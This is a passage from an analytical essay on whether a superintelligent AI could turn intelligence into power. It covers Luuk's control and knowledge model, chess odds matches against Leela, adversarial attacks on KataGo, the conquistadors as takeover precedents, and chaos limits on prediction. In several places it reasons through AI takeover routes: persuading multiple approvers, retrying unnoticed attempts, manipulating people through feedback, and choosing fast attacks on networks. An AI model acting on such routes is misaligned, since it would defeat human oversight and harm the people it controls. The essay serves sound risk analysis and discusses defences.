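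Capability is different from power, but that doesn't show that it would be hard for an AI to turn one into the other. A company that buys a very capable system usually wants to use it, which means giving it access to accounts, machines and customers. Human power also depends on technology that people had to invent and build, so a system that was better at inventing might gain power sooner than a less capable one.

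### A project that waits for experiments

The effect of a bottleneck is easy to calculate. Suppose that a research project takes ten years, of which the team spends six thinking and four waiting for experiments to finish. If *w* is the share of the time spent waiting and thinking becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

*S* = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*).

Here *w* is 0.4. Thinking ten times faster makes the project only about 2.2 times faster, and thinking a hundred times faster, about 2.46 times. Even infinitely fast thought would make it only 1/0.4 = 2.5 times faster, because the four years of waiting remain. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to estimate the gain from adding processors.

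This is a strong argument against assuming that technology would advance faster in proportion to an AI's thinking speed. But it assumes that the project needs the same experiments whoever is thinking. A better scientist might see that half of them are unnecessary. The waiting would then fall from four years to two, and the limit on the speed-up would rise from 2.5 times to 5. If only one experiment in ten is needed, the project could finish in under five months instead of ten years, 25 times faster. The possible speed-up therefore depends heavily on how much better than humans an AI could be at choosing experiments.

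### Luuk's model

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, has tried to put a limit on that advantage. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, starts by splitting an agent's ability to affect the world into three factors. *I* is its intelligence, meaning its skill at picking hypotheses that turn out to be right. *K* is the relevant knowledge it has. *C* is its control, the set of actions that its permissions, tools and physical access allow it to take. Each runs from 0 to 1, and he combines them as

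competence = *IKC* + *KC* + *C*.

The term *IKC* covers new discoveries, which need all three factors. *KC* covers following known recipes, which takes little intelligence. *C* alone covers what an agent can do just because it is in charge. Luuk's example is a ruler of ordinary ability who inherits an autocratic state and does enormous harm without understanding economics or public health. He illustrates the importance of knowledge with Archimedes, who was probably as brilliant as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity, because the necessary mathematics and measurements did not exist until two thousand years later.

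If *C* is zero, competence is zero too, which seems reasonable for a mind that can't act on anything or communicate with anyone. But the formula, which simplifies to *C*(1 + *K* + *IK*), also gives control the most weight by construction. Doubling control doubles competence, while raising intelligence from zero to the maximum increases competence by at most half. Luuk says the formula is an accounting device and not a calibrated law, and it would be a mistake to use it as evidence that control matters more than intelligence.

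His calculation about experiments has more content. An agent faces a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction *r* would turn out to be productive. With probability *b* it picks the best productive one, and otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of a productive pick is therefore *b* + (1 − *b*)*r*. Every test takes the same time whoever chooses it, so a smarter agent with *b*₁ makes progress faster than a less intelligent agent with *b*₂ by a factor of

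*M* = [*b*₁ + (1 − *b*₁)*r*] / [*b*₂ + (1 − *b*₂)*r*].

Luuk calls an agent "superintelligent" at *b* = 0.9 and "regular" at *b* = 0.1. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, the superintelligent agent picks a productive one 91% of the time and the regular agent 19% of the time, so *M*, the ratio of the two rates, is about 4.8. If half are productive, random guessing works quite well and *M* falls to 1.7. As problems get harder and productive hypotheses become rarer, *M* rises towards a limit of *b*₁/*b*₂, which is 9 for these two agents.

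Luuk then simulated complete research programmes. Each had a hundred real hypotheses, some testable only after the agent had confirmed others, and most also had many duds. A test took 1 unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones. In two scenarios, one digital and one physical, ten important tests also needed authorization, which made each of them 20 times slower in the digital scenario and 5 times slower in the physical one. The table gives the average time, over a hundred runs, that an agent took to make every gain it could find.

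| Scenario | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in place, no added duds | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge in place, 75% duds | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital, little knowledge, 90% duds | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| The same, with authorization delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, little knowledge, 90% duds | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| The same, with authorization delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

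Luuk sees a dilemma here for people who expect a superintelligence to pull ahead quickly. Intelligence hardly helps when the remaining work is easy, as in the top row. It helps a lot if the pool is full of duds, but mostly because the regular agent becomes slower, while the superintelligent agent takes about 13 units instead of 12. If each test is slow, the work can take a long time even with a large speed-up.

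The authorization delays slowed the superintelligent agent more in relative terms, because it had wasted so little time before. In the digital scenario, they made it 4.9 times slower and the regular agent only 1.6 times slower. But they added slightly more time to the regular agent's work, about 56 units compared with 41, and the superintelligent agent still finished in about a third of the regular agent's time.

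A speed-up of 9 could be decisive, even though it is far smaller than the millionfold advantage sometimes discussed. If a physical test takes a month, the superintelligent agent in the fifth row finishes in about ten months and the regular agent in a little over seven years. A country that got its weapons six years before its enemy would be very hard to resist. Luuk's simulation includes no rivals, so it doesn't measure how much such a lead would help.

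### What the model leaves out

The ceiling of 9 depends on Luuk's choice of *b*₂ = 0.1 for the regular agent, which he didn't base on any measurement of human scientists. On some problems people may do far worse. The ceiling is 100 at *b*₂ = 0.009 and 1,000 at 0.0009. Luuk also simulated these weaker agents, and in the physical scenario without delays the superintelligent agent beat them by factors of 55 and 82.

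If *b*₂ is zero, which his formula excludes, there is no ceiling. Suppose that one hypothesis in a million is productive and people can only guess which. An agent with *b*₁ = 0.9 picks a good one nine times out of ten, so *M* is about 900,000. Chimpanzees are probably in that position with most problems in physics. It isn't obvious that humans face any such problem that matters for power, but if they do, a superintelligence would be most useful there.

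The model also limits how much intelligence can help. A perfect agent, with *b* = 1, always picks the best hypothesis available, yet it is only 2 to 12% faster than the superintelligent one. Luuk takes this as a sign that extra cleverness would add little, but the agents can only choose from a list that somebody else has written. They all end up with about the same total gains, and intelligence affects only how soon they get there. The model thus assumes what Davis remarked about saving time. Real scientists also think of hypotheses that are not on any list, and a better theory can make a hundred separate experiments pointless.

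Luuk calls the fixed time per test the model's strongest assumption. A superintelligent agent might find a faster substitute for a slow test, or design one experiment that answers many questions. For example, if exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. If chemists can mix the compounds without spoiling the effect, they can test half of them together, then half of whichever group contains the right one, and so on, finding it in ten tests. Human chemists already know this method, but it shows how much the design of a test can matter, and the agents in the simulation can't improve the design of their tests.

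Luuk replies that a new method is itself a hypothesis, which someone has to check against reality at the usual speed. That is true, but the method needs this check only once. If validating a new test takes as long as running twenty old ones, and the new test then runs a hundred times faster, it saves time overall after 21 uses. Luuk grants that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that his simulation doesn't capture this.

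Running many experiments at once doesn't fully remove the wait either. Nine hundred laboratories can test nine hundred drugs in the time one laboratory takes to test one, but if each trial must follow patients for five years, they all wait five years. Extra laboratories help even less when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. They also cost money and need permission, so an agent that relies on them needs more control to start with.

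If a superintelligence could work out the answers from what people already know, it could skip the experiments. Bostrom thinks it might infer a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk's counterexample is the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 but didn't detect until 2012. The delay came from building the machines, so faster thinking about the theory would not have shortened it much. But an AI seeking power would seldom need new fundamental physics. Engineers routinely use well-tested principles and parts to design things that work, and software engineers can often test a design in seconds. Luuk accepts that his argument is weakest in purely digital work, where an agent can run trials quickly and in parallel.

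### Getting the missing inputs

The best objection to treating these bottlenecks as fixed is that a smart agent would try to get whatever it lacked. It could earn money, for example, or persuade someone to grant it permission. A writer in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei machines of loving grace* doubts that anyone can confidently rule out ways to speed up or get around the obstacles on Amodei's list.

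Bottlenecks can slow an AI even if they aren't all permanent. One slow step can make a twenty-step plan take years, even if the AI has found a way around the other nineteen. But the AI can choose a plan that avoids the slowest obstacles. How quickly it could gain power depends on which resources it lacks and who controls them.

Money can grow quickly from a small start, but rapid growth is hard to sustain. An AI that began with $1 million would have about a trillion dollars after 20 years if it doubled its money every year, or after 20 months if it doubled it every month. Few investors manage even yearly doubling for long. Profitable opportunities also become scarcer as a fortune grows, because a trader with a trillion dollars moves the price of whatever it tries to buy. By then, other people would have noticed the AI and might have started to trade against it, tax it or sue it.

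People sometimes willingly give AI systems permission to act. Luuk notes the commercial pressure to let these systems take a wide range of actions and to remove approval steps that slow them down. A useful enough AI might be given most of the control it needs without deceiving anybody.

Where owners do guard a permission, persuading one person may not be enough. Suppose five people must separately approve a dangerous action, and an AI has a 90% chance of persuading each of them. It gets all five approvals 59% of the time. If its chance with each person is 50%, it succeeds about 3% of the time. These figures assume that the five decide independently, but an AI might convince one of them to help persuade the others. It might also try again after a failure, though every attempt gives someone a chance to report it.

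Some people argue that any sufficiently complicated system has a flaw that leads to full control, and that a superintelligence would find it. Luuk points out that the agent would also need the access to exploit the flaw, and would have to act before the defenders respond. Whether it can do so depends on the system, so no general claim about intelligence can settle it. In his classification, the fastest routes to catastrophic power are taking over a dangerous machine that already exists and is poorly secured, and winning a conflict that software alone can win. The slowest is inventing and building something new in the physical world.

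Equipment is probably the hardest input to get quickly. A factory for advanced computer chips takes years to build and depends on specialized machines from suppliers around the world. An AI might design a better factory in an afternoon, but it would still have to get the site excavated, the machines delivered and the faults found. Taking over an existing factory would be faster, but the AI would have to make a deal with the owners or defeat them.

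## Contests between a smarter side and a stronger one

An AI that tried to use force to take what it lacked would begin smarter than its opponents but far weaker. In most conflicts, nobody can measure either advantage precisely. Chess is an exception, since ratings measure the players' skill and anyone can count the pieces.

### Chess with missing pieces

When two chess players are badly matched, the better one can give "odds" by starting with a piece missing. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* describes an amateur's attempt to find out what odds it would take to beat Stockfish 14, a leading engine. The amateur was rated about 1,100 and the engine about 3,549, so the Elo formula predicts that the amateur would score roughly one point in 1.3 million games without odds. When Stockfish started without its queen, the amateur won nine games out of ten by avoiding big blunders and trading pieces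 at every chance. Trading helps because, by the usual count of piece values, an extra queen is a 30% advantage at the start and a 50% advantage once the bishops and knights are off the board. With only an extra rook, the amateur needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win.

The experiment was a reply to Robert Miles, who had compared humanity fighting an AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. An amateur who starts with an extra queen can win that game.

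But Stockfish was a poor choice of opponent. It picks the moves that do best against perfect replies, and without a queen, every move loses to perfect replies. It therefore rates a move that would confuse a human about the same as one that would only delay the loss.

The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on DeepMind's AlphaZero, had similar trouble at first. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) says that their ordinary networks played worse as more pieces went missing, especially bishops. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the remedy, which was to train new networks on odds games against an engine that imitates strong human players.

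Marcogio9 also gives the result of an unofficial match with the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, and VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* covers matches with three other grandmasters. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the odds bots on his home computers, summarized the blitz (fast chess) games at knight odds when he replied to Ansari in the forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. The rook-odds results below come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), and the last row comes from its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). "15 + 10" means each player gets 15 minutes for the whole game plus 10 seconds for each move.

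| Leela plays without | Human opponent | Human's time | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight (ordinary network) | David Navara, March 2024 | Rapid and blitz | Lost 3–7 |
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | 15 + 10 | Won 15–3 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang, late 2024 | Rapid and blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 60 + 30 | Lost 3.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Top-50 grandmasters, to April 2025 | Mostly 3 + 2 | About 180 games, no losses |
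| Rook | Top-50 grandmasters, 2025 | Mostly 3 + 2 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | Club field with an average rating of 2,166 | 90 + 30 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | 3 + 1 | Lost 14–20 |

Xiong was the only player to finish ahead in that last challenge, which several other grandmasters also attempted. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost 9.5–4.5 at rook odds and was surprised by the margin. Leela Chess Zero puts the break-even point for blitz at full queen odds close to the level of an International Master, the title below grandmaster, with a rating of about 2,400.

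One reviewer of the amateur's experiment concluded that Leela had "severely undermined" its main result. The finding that enough material beats any amount of skill still holds, but the experiment's estimate of the rating a human needs to win with a queen's advantage was more than a thousand points too low. The time limit may explain part of that difference, since a human playing blitz has only a few minutes for the whole game.

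Kaufman (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, reports that past a certain point, more calculation makes Leela play worse in odds games. A deep search finds the refutation of every trick, so the engine picks moves that only delay the loss, while a shallower search still chooses tricks that a human would probably fall for. Kaufman limited Leela to about 20,000 positions per move at knight odds, later raised to 30,000, and to only 800 at queen odds. Another forum member, Uri Blass, objected that this is a defect in the search, and that a proper search would weigh each reply by how likely the opponent is to play it. Kaufman agreed, but said that nobody had yet found a better method.

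Leela beats grandmasters from lost positions because its developers trained it on how strong humans go wrong. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds games, finding the best move matters much less than keeping up the tension. This qualifies premise 2, the step from intelligence to power. Stockfish was already far better at chess than any human, but that skill helped surprisingly little from a losing position without a model of the opponent.

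### What an extra piece is worth

An extra piece helps a strong player more than a weak one. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight makes up for about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is near International Master level, perhaps 600 at a rating of 1,800, and about 50 among eight-year-olds, who constantly lose pieces by accident. An engine can therefore give much larger odds to a weak player than to a strong one. By the same reasoning, humanity's lead in factories and soldiers would protect it less if governments reacted slowly or worked against each other.

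Extra time also favours the side with more pieces, as *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* explains. At rook odds, Leela performed like a player rated 2,909 in blitz but only 2,321 in the Jerusalem games, where the humans had 90 minutes and Leela still moved at blitz speed. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that with that much time, an International Master would break even at rook odds and a strong grandmaster at knight odds. Even so, nobody in Jerusalem won at rook odds with an accuracy score below 97%, and some players lost with scores above 90%. Moderate extra time isn't enough for everybody either. One amateur rated about 2,000 lost 110 games in a row at knight odds, mostly with ten minutes on the clock, according to Kaufman's *Update on "LeelaKnightOdds"*.

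Some handicaps are too large for any player to overcome. In a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, someone who had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games of chess reports beating Leela, after about nine tries, when it started without its bishops and knights. Leela had only a queen and two rooks besides its king and pawns, and it couldn't keep avoiding trades. A player with only a king can never give checkmate, however skilled.

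There is therefore a limit, but people have been bad at guessing where it is. Kaufman doubts that anyone in the project imagined two years earlier that Leela would be easily beating grandmasters at rook odds.

### Luck and long series

Unlike chess, poker has hidden cards and plenty of luck, so a poor player often beats a good one over an evening. In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals. After 120,000 hands it was ahead by an average of 0.147 big blinds a hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets in each hand.

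That was a crushing margin by professional standards, yet it would hardly show in a short session. Suppose that the result of one hand typically varies by 15 big blinds (its standard deviation). The expected lead grows in proportion to the number of hands *n*, but the luck grows only with √*n*. After 100 hands the program expects to lead by 14.7 big blinds, with a typical swing of 150, so it is ahead only about 54% of the time. For the expected lead to reach twice the typical swing takes

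*n* = (2 × 15 / 0.147)² ≈ 42,000 hands.

In 2019 Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker. It won an average of 0.048 big blinds a hand over 10,000 hands. The standard error was 0.025, and it would have been larger without a statistical method that removed some of the effect of luck.

The same arithmetic holds for any long series of contests. Suppose that the smarter side wins each round with probability *p*, and that the rounds are independent. Its chance of winning most of *n* rounds is roughly

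Φ( (*p* − ½)·√*n* / √(*p*(1 − *p*)) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations above the mean. If *p* is 55%, the smarter side wins a best-of-seven series about 61% of the time, a best-of-101 about 84% and a best-of-1,001 about 99.9%. Luck gives the weaker side a good chance in one contest and almost none in a thousand.

Winning 55% of rounds helps the smarter side only if it can survive losing the other 45%. A trading program that risks a little on each deal can survive those losses, but an AI that its developers would shut down after one failed attempt would have to win every round. If it needed ten wins in a row at 55% each, it would have about a 1 in 400 chance of success. Repeated attempts favor the AI when it can fail unnoticed and needs only one success. With a 10% chance per attempt, it would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least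 once in 22 attempts.

### Go programs that lose to amateurs

The rounds of a series aren't independent if one side has a weakness that the other can exploit repeatedly. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to attack KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it played badly enough that human amateurs could beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, then learnt its approach and won 14 games out of 15 against a KataGo-based program, without computer help during play.

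An amateur beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every professional. No single rating scale can represent this cycle. KataGo's average performance was superhuman, but it didn't predict KataGo's results against opponents that exploited its flaw.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions like those that had fooled it. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers still won most games against every defended program.

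The successful attacks on KataGo are evidence that a system can be far better than humans and still lose to them, though the attackers had unusual advantages. They could practise for an enormous number of games against a copy of KataGo that didn't change. People might have the same advantages over an AI that they had built and still held on their own computers, but probably not over one that had escaped and was learning from its defeats.

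A milder version of this happened in the Benjamin match. VnExpress reports that he won his first two games by steering for closed positions with symmetrical pawns, which have long troubled chess engines. When he couldn't get such positions in the next two games, Leela held him to draws.

### When weak countries win wars

War is much harder to score. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied about two hundred wars since 1800 in which one side had roughly ten times the other's strength, measured by population and armed forces. The stronger side won about 71% of them overall. It won close to 90% in the first half of the nineteenth century but fewer than half after 1950.

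Arreguín-Toft argues that results depend on whether the two sides fight in the same way. When they did, for example army against army, the stronger side won 76% of the time. When they fought in opposite ways, as when guerrillas avoid battle with a regular army, the weaker side won 63% of the time, so a side with a tenth of the resources can have better than even odds in that kind of war.

None of this evidence measures intelligence. Weak countries also won because foreign powers armed them, or because voters in the stronger country lost interest in a distant war. Their victories were also usually limited. North Vietnam outlasted the United States but never came close to governing it. To dominate humanity, as in premise 3, an AI would have to take over the stronger side, and wars in which the stronger side goes home are poor evidence that it could.

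### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo points to three men who led the weaker side and still conquered large regions, all within a few years of one another. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he held the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal between 1510 and 1515, giving that small, distant kingdom great influence over Indian Ocean trade.

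Kokotajlo argues that their technology was better than their opponents' but not overwhelmingly so, and that they also had experience and a talent for exploiting local quarrels. He reasons that if advantages of that size were enough, an AI might not need an enormous lead to take over a region or more.

Many historians would object to the story of a few hundred men defeating an empire. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), stresses that Indigenous allies did much of the fighting. Tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities joined the final campaign against the Mexica (the Aztecs), far outnumbering the Spaniards. The Spaniards had fled the Mexica capital, Tenochtitlan, the year before, losing hundreds of men, and smallpox had then killed much of the city's population, including the new emperor. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed an earlier emperor,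 setting off the civil war that was just ending when Pizarro arrived. The last independent Inca state survived until 1572.

Kokotajlo includes Afonso partly because disease can't explain his success, since the peoples around the Indian Ocean had lived with the same diseases as Europeans for centuries. But Afonso also had allies, including Timoji, a local privateer who encouraged the attack on Goa and supplied men for it. The Portuguese lost the city within months and had to retake it, they failed to capture Aden in 1513, and they held mostly ports.

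Not all historians think technology was secondary. Camilla Townsend argues that steel, ships and the ability to call for reinforcements from overseas gave the Spaniards an advantage that the Mexica recognised.

Three successes are also weak evidence about the odds unless we count the failures. For example, Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four are known to have survived.

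The historians' objections count strongly against the idea that better weapons alone won Mexico. The epidemic was luck, but the alliances show that a small party can end up directing much larger forces than its own by joining an existing conflict. The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to fight the Mexica and may have thought they were using Cortés. An AI could look for partners in the same position, such as a government losing a war. But the conquistadors were no more intelligent than the people they conquered. Like MIRI's time traveller, they had a lead in what they knew and carried. These cases are therefore evidence about how large a lead in power has to be, but hardly any evidence about whether intelligence produces one.

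### Who sets the rules

*When do brains beat brawn in chess* concedes that the real world, unlike chess, has secrets, new technology and betrayal, all of which favour the more intelligent side. A knight can't change sides mid-game, and a player who is a rook down can't build another. The paper adds that a hostile AI could also be much further behind in resources than a player who is missing a queen, if the world's armies discovered it early, while it still relied on people for electricity.

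Fixed rules also help the machine, though. Anicker (2025), in *When machines take over*, uses professional chess as a model for how superhuman AI may affect other fields, but notes that games are structured and calculable, and that a program can produce its own training data by playing against itself. Leela's makers could test a new idea in thousands of games, but nobody can fight thousands of real wars to see which plan works, so an AI's first attempt at taking power might be much clumsier than its chess.

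In the odds matches, people chose the handicap and the clock, and the choice of clock often decided the result. Benjamin won his match with an hour on the clock, while the top-fifty grandmasters, most of whom had three minutes, didn't win a game. An AI that could choose its contest would presumably prefer a fast one, such as an attack on computer networks that was over before officials could meet, to a slow struggle over land and factories. People can choose the terms too, by requiring a waiting period before a machine's decision takes effect, or by keeping a power station off the network so that someone has to be there to operate it.

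## Chaos, uncertainty and the limits of prediction

Choosing a favourable contest takes foresight, but some things are impossible to predict far ahead. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that "nothing would be uncertain", past or future, to a mind that knew all the forces of nature and the exact state of everything at one instant. Heninger and Johnson cite him as the source of the idea that enough intelligence could make the world fully predictable, and they use chaos theory to argue against it.

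A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but tiny differences in how it starts soon lead to large differences in what it does. It isn't random, because someone who knew its starting state perfectly could in principle calculate its whole future. But every measurement has some error, and in a chaotic system a small error *d*₀ grows exponentially. After a time *t* it has become

*d* = *d*₀ · e^(*kt*),

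where *k* measures how fast errors grow. A forecast is useful until its error reaches *D*, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting *d* equal to *D* and solving for the time gives the prediction horizon,

*T* = (1/*k*) · ln(*D*/*d*₀).

The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, so long forecasts require extremely accurate measurements. Suppose that errors double every day and a forecaster can tolerate an error a thousand times as large as her initial error. Her horizon is then about ten days. Doubling the accuracy of her instruments adds one day. To see twenty days ahead, she would have to measure a thousand times more accurately, and to see thirty days ahead, a million times more accurately.

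Greater intelligence can help her build those instruments and find a more accurate theory, which matters because errors caused by a mistaken theory grow in the same way. But *k* depends on the system and on what she wants to forecast about it, and thinking harder about the same forecast doesn't change *k*.

Chaos can also be very slow. According to AI Impacts, errors in predicting the activity of neurons typically grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) in less than a second, while errors in predicting the churning of the Earth's mantle probably take at least 100,000 years to grow that much. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that errors in predicting the orbits of the inner planets take about five million years. This makes the solar system chaotic, but astronomers can still predict eclipses centuries ahead.

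### Twelve bounces

AI Impacts uses a simplified version of pinball to show how severe a limit chaos can impose. Three round disks are arranged in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gaps between them (*L*) are 5 cm. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose that the ball's path is a small distance *x* to one side of where the player thinks it is. It hits the disk at a slightly different point, where the surface faces a direction that differs by an angle of at least *x*/*R*. Reflection doubles this difference, so the ball leaves at an angle that is wrong by at least 2*x*/*R*. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next disk, it is off course by at least

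(2*L*/*R*) · *x* = 5*x*.

Every bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. If the player knows the ball's position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the error after 12 bounces is at least 5¹² times as large, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the centre of the next disk might miss it. Measuring the position a thousand times more accurately would let the player predict at most ln 1,000 / ln 5 ≈ 4.3 more bounces.

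AI Impacts concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces of a pinball, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from knowing the ball's position more precisely than an atom's width. For something as heavy as an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, the principle actually permits errors more than ten million times smaller than an atom, which would raise the limit to about 22 bounces. Heat and the roughness of the metal would probably make the forecast fail well before that. The correction makes little difference to the argument, since even a ten-million-fold gain in accuracy adds only ten bounces.

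More precise measurement would still extend prediction somewhat. Someone who knows the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, so a machine that measured it to atomic precision could predict about four times as far ahead.

### From unpredictable balls to limited strategies

Heninger and Johnson generalize from cases like this. They argue that being very good at a task usually involves predicting the results of one's choices, so even a superintelligence can't be very good at a task where chaos prevents such predictions. If many important tasks are like this, a superintelligence would have less of an advantage over humans than people tend to assume.

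AI Impacts applies the argument to a kind of story some people tell about AI. An AI locked in a box says something to its keeper, who then uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets. This starts a chain of events that is too complicated for any human to follow and ends with tiny factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this ridiculous, and it is surely right about that plan, because the outcome would depend on something chaotic somewhere in the chain.

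Mathematicians can prove a limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast the details of a particular system. It is only a conjecture that a strategy for gaining power would need forecasts beyond that limit, and pinball gives a reason to doubt it. AI Impacts explains that professional players catch the ball on a flipper and then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They rarely need to know where a ball will be after 12 bounces, because they avoid the parts of the board where it would bounce that much. We can therefore infer very little about how many points a player can score from the limit on predicting the ball.

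A planner can often avoid the unpredictable in the same way. An AI could make money by writing software that people would pay for, instead of trying to guess share prices a year ahead. Chaos would protect humanity only if every plan that could succeed depended on a forecast that nobody can make. No one has shown that this is true, or that an AI could avoid all such forecasts. Taking over the world would provoke reactions from millions of people, who would be harder to avoid than three disks.

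Another objection is that the argument would rule out human achievements too. In 1961, when President Kennedy proposed landing people on the Moon, nobody could have forecast the weather on the launch date or who would be president by then. NASA succeeded anyway, so chaos can't make all long plans futile. To show that it would stop an AI from doing much better than us, one would have to argue that humans have already discovered most of the regularities worth using, which seems unlikely, since we keep discovering more. But this objection doesn't refute the more modest claim that chaos narrows the gap between AI and humans on some tasks.

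Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that many chaotic systems have predictable averages. A casino can predict its yearly profits quite well even though it can't predict where the roulette ball will land. They add that in some systems the averages also change unpredictably, or depend on how the system started. In those cases, a forecaster may be unable to work out even the odds.

### Correcting the ball at every bounce

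The 12-bounce limit applies to a player who launches the ball and then only watches. Suppose a robot can see the ball to within 0.1 mm and nudge it before each bounce. Without nudges, the error would grow fivefold with each bounce and reach 62.5 mm by the fourth, when the ball would be lost. With nudges, the error grows only to 0.5 mm before the robot brings it back to about 0.1 mm. The robot can therefore control the ball for a million bounces while predicting only one bounce ahead at a time.

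The nudges don't have to be perfect. If the robot removes a fraction *c* of the error each time, the next bounce multiplies what is left by five, so from one bounce to the next the error changes by a factor of

5 · (1 − *c*).

This is less than 1 whenever *c* is more than 80%, so the error stays small as long as the robot removes more than 80% of it each time.

Each additional bounce of delay requires the robot's measurements to be five times as accurate. A robot that can act only at every third bounce can still correct the errors, which reach 12.5 mm, but one that can act only at every fourth bounce will lose the ball. In a chaotic system, then, a small gain in speed can help as much as a large gain in accuracy, and machines are especially likely to have an advantage in speed.

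Physicists have studied such methods since 1990, when Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a way to control chaos with very small pushes. A chaotic system often passes close to patterns of motion that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them. Their method is to wait until the system comes near one of these patterns, then make slight adjustments to keep it there. This requires knowing how the system behaves near the chosen pattern, but it doesn't require a long forecast. Later that year, William Ditto and colleagues used the method to control a chaotically swaying metal ribbon.

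Sensitivity to small differences can even make a system take less effort to steer. In the 1980s NASA sent an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet using little fuel, because small course changes near the Earth and the Moon had large effects later.

Something similar seems to hold in economics. In 2021 Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen modelled someone who can revise her decisions as conditions change. They found that short-term forecasts can partly replace long-term ones, and that predicting the near future can matter much more than predicting the distant future, even when changing course is expensive.

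Feedback has limits too. The robot needs a continuous view of the ball and a way to push it, and an AI might have neither when trying to steer a government or an army. People who noticed that something was steering them would also try to resist, unlike a ball. And if a plan depends on a single surprise attack, there may be no chance to correct it once the attack has begun.

These points also apply to manipulating people. AI Impacts argues that chaos in the brain would make a perfect copy of somebody's brain behave differently from the original within about a second. If so, an AI couldn't rehearse a conversation on a simulated person and then use whichever words had worked. That would make manipulation harder, though AI Impacts says it hasn't checked this against the most effective brainwashing humans have managed. But swindlers do well without simulating anyone. They use feedback control,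 watching how the victim reacts and changing their story when it isn't working. Chaos therefore protects people less from an AI that talks to them every day, and can adjust in this way, than from one that gets to say a single sentence.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is probably the best-studied case of chaos that matters in daily life. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the usual forecasting limit of about two weeks to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

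Three years later the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to think the limit might be absolute. The horizon formula assumes that small errors grow at the same rate as large ones, so each improvement in measurement adds the same amount of time. But in the atmosphere, an error in a small gust grows much faster than an error in a large storm system. Suppose that an error takes seven days to spread from large weather systems to the whole globe, half as long to reach those large systems from medium-sized ones, half as long again to reach the medium-sized ones from small ones, and so on. The total time is

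7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … = 14 days,

however small the first error is. (These numbers are only an illustration.) Meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect.

More recent estimates are slightly higher. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 study by Zhang and colleagues, who found that reducing today's measurement errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In other studies with detailed physical models, errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts gives some skill up to about 23 days.

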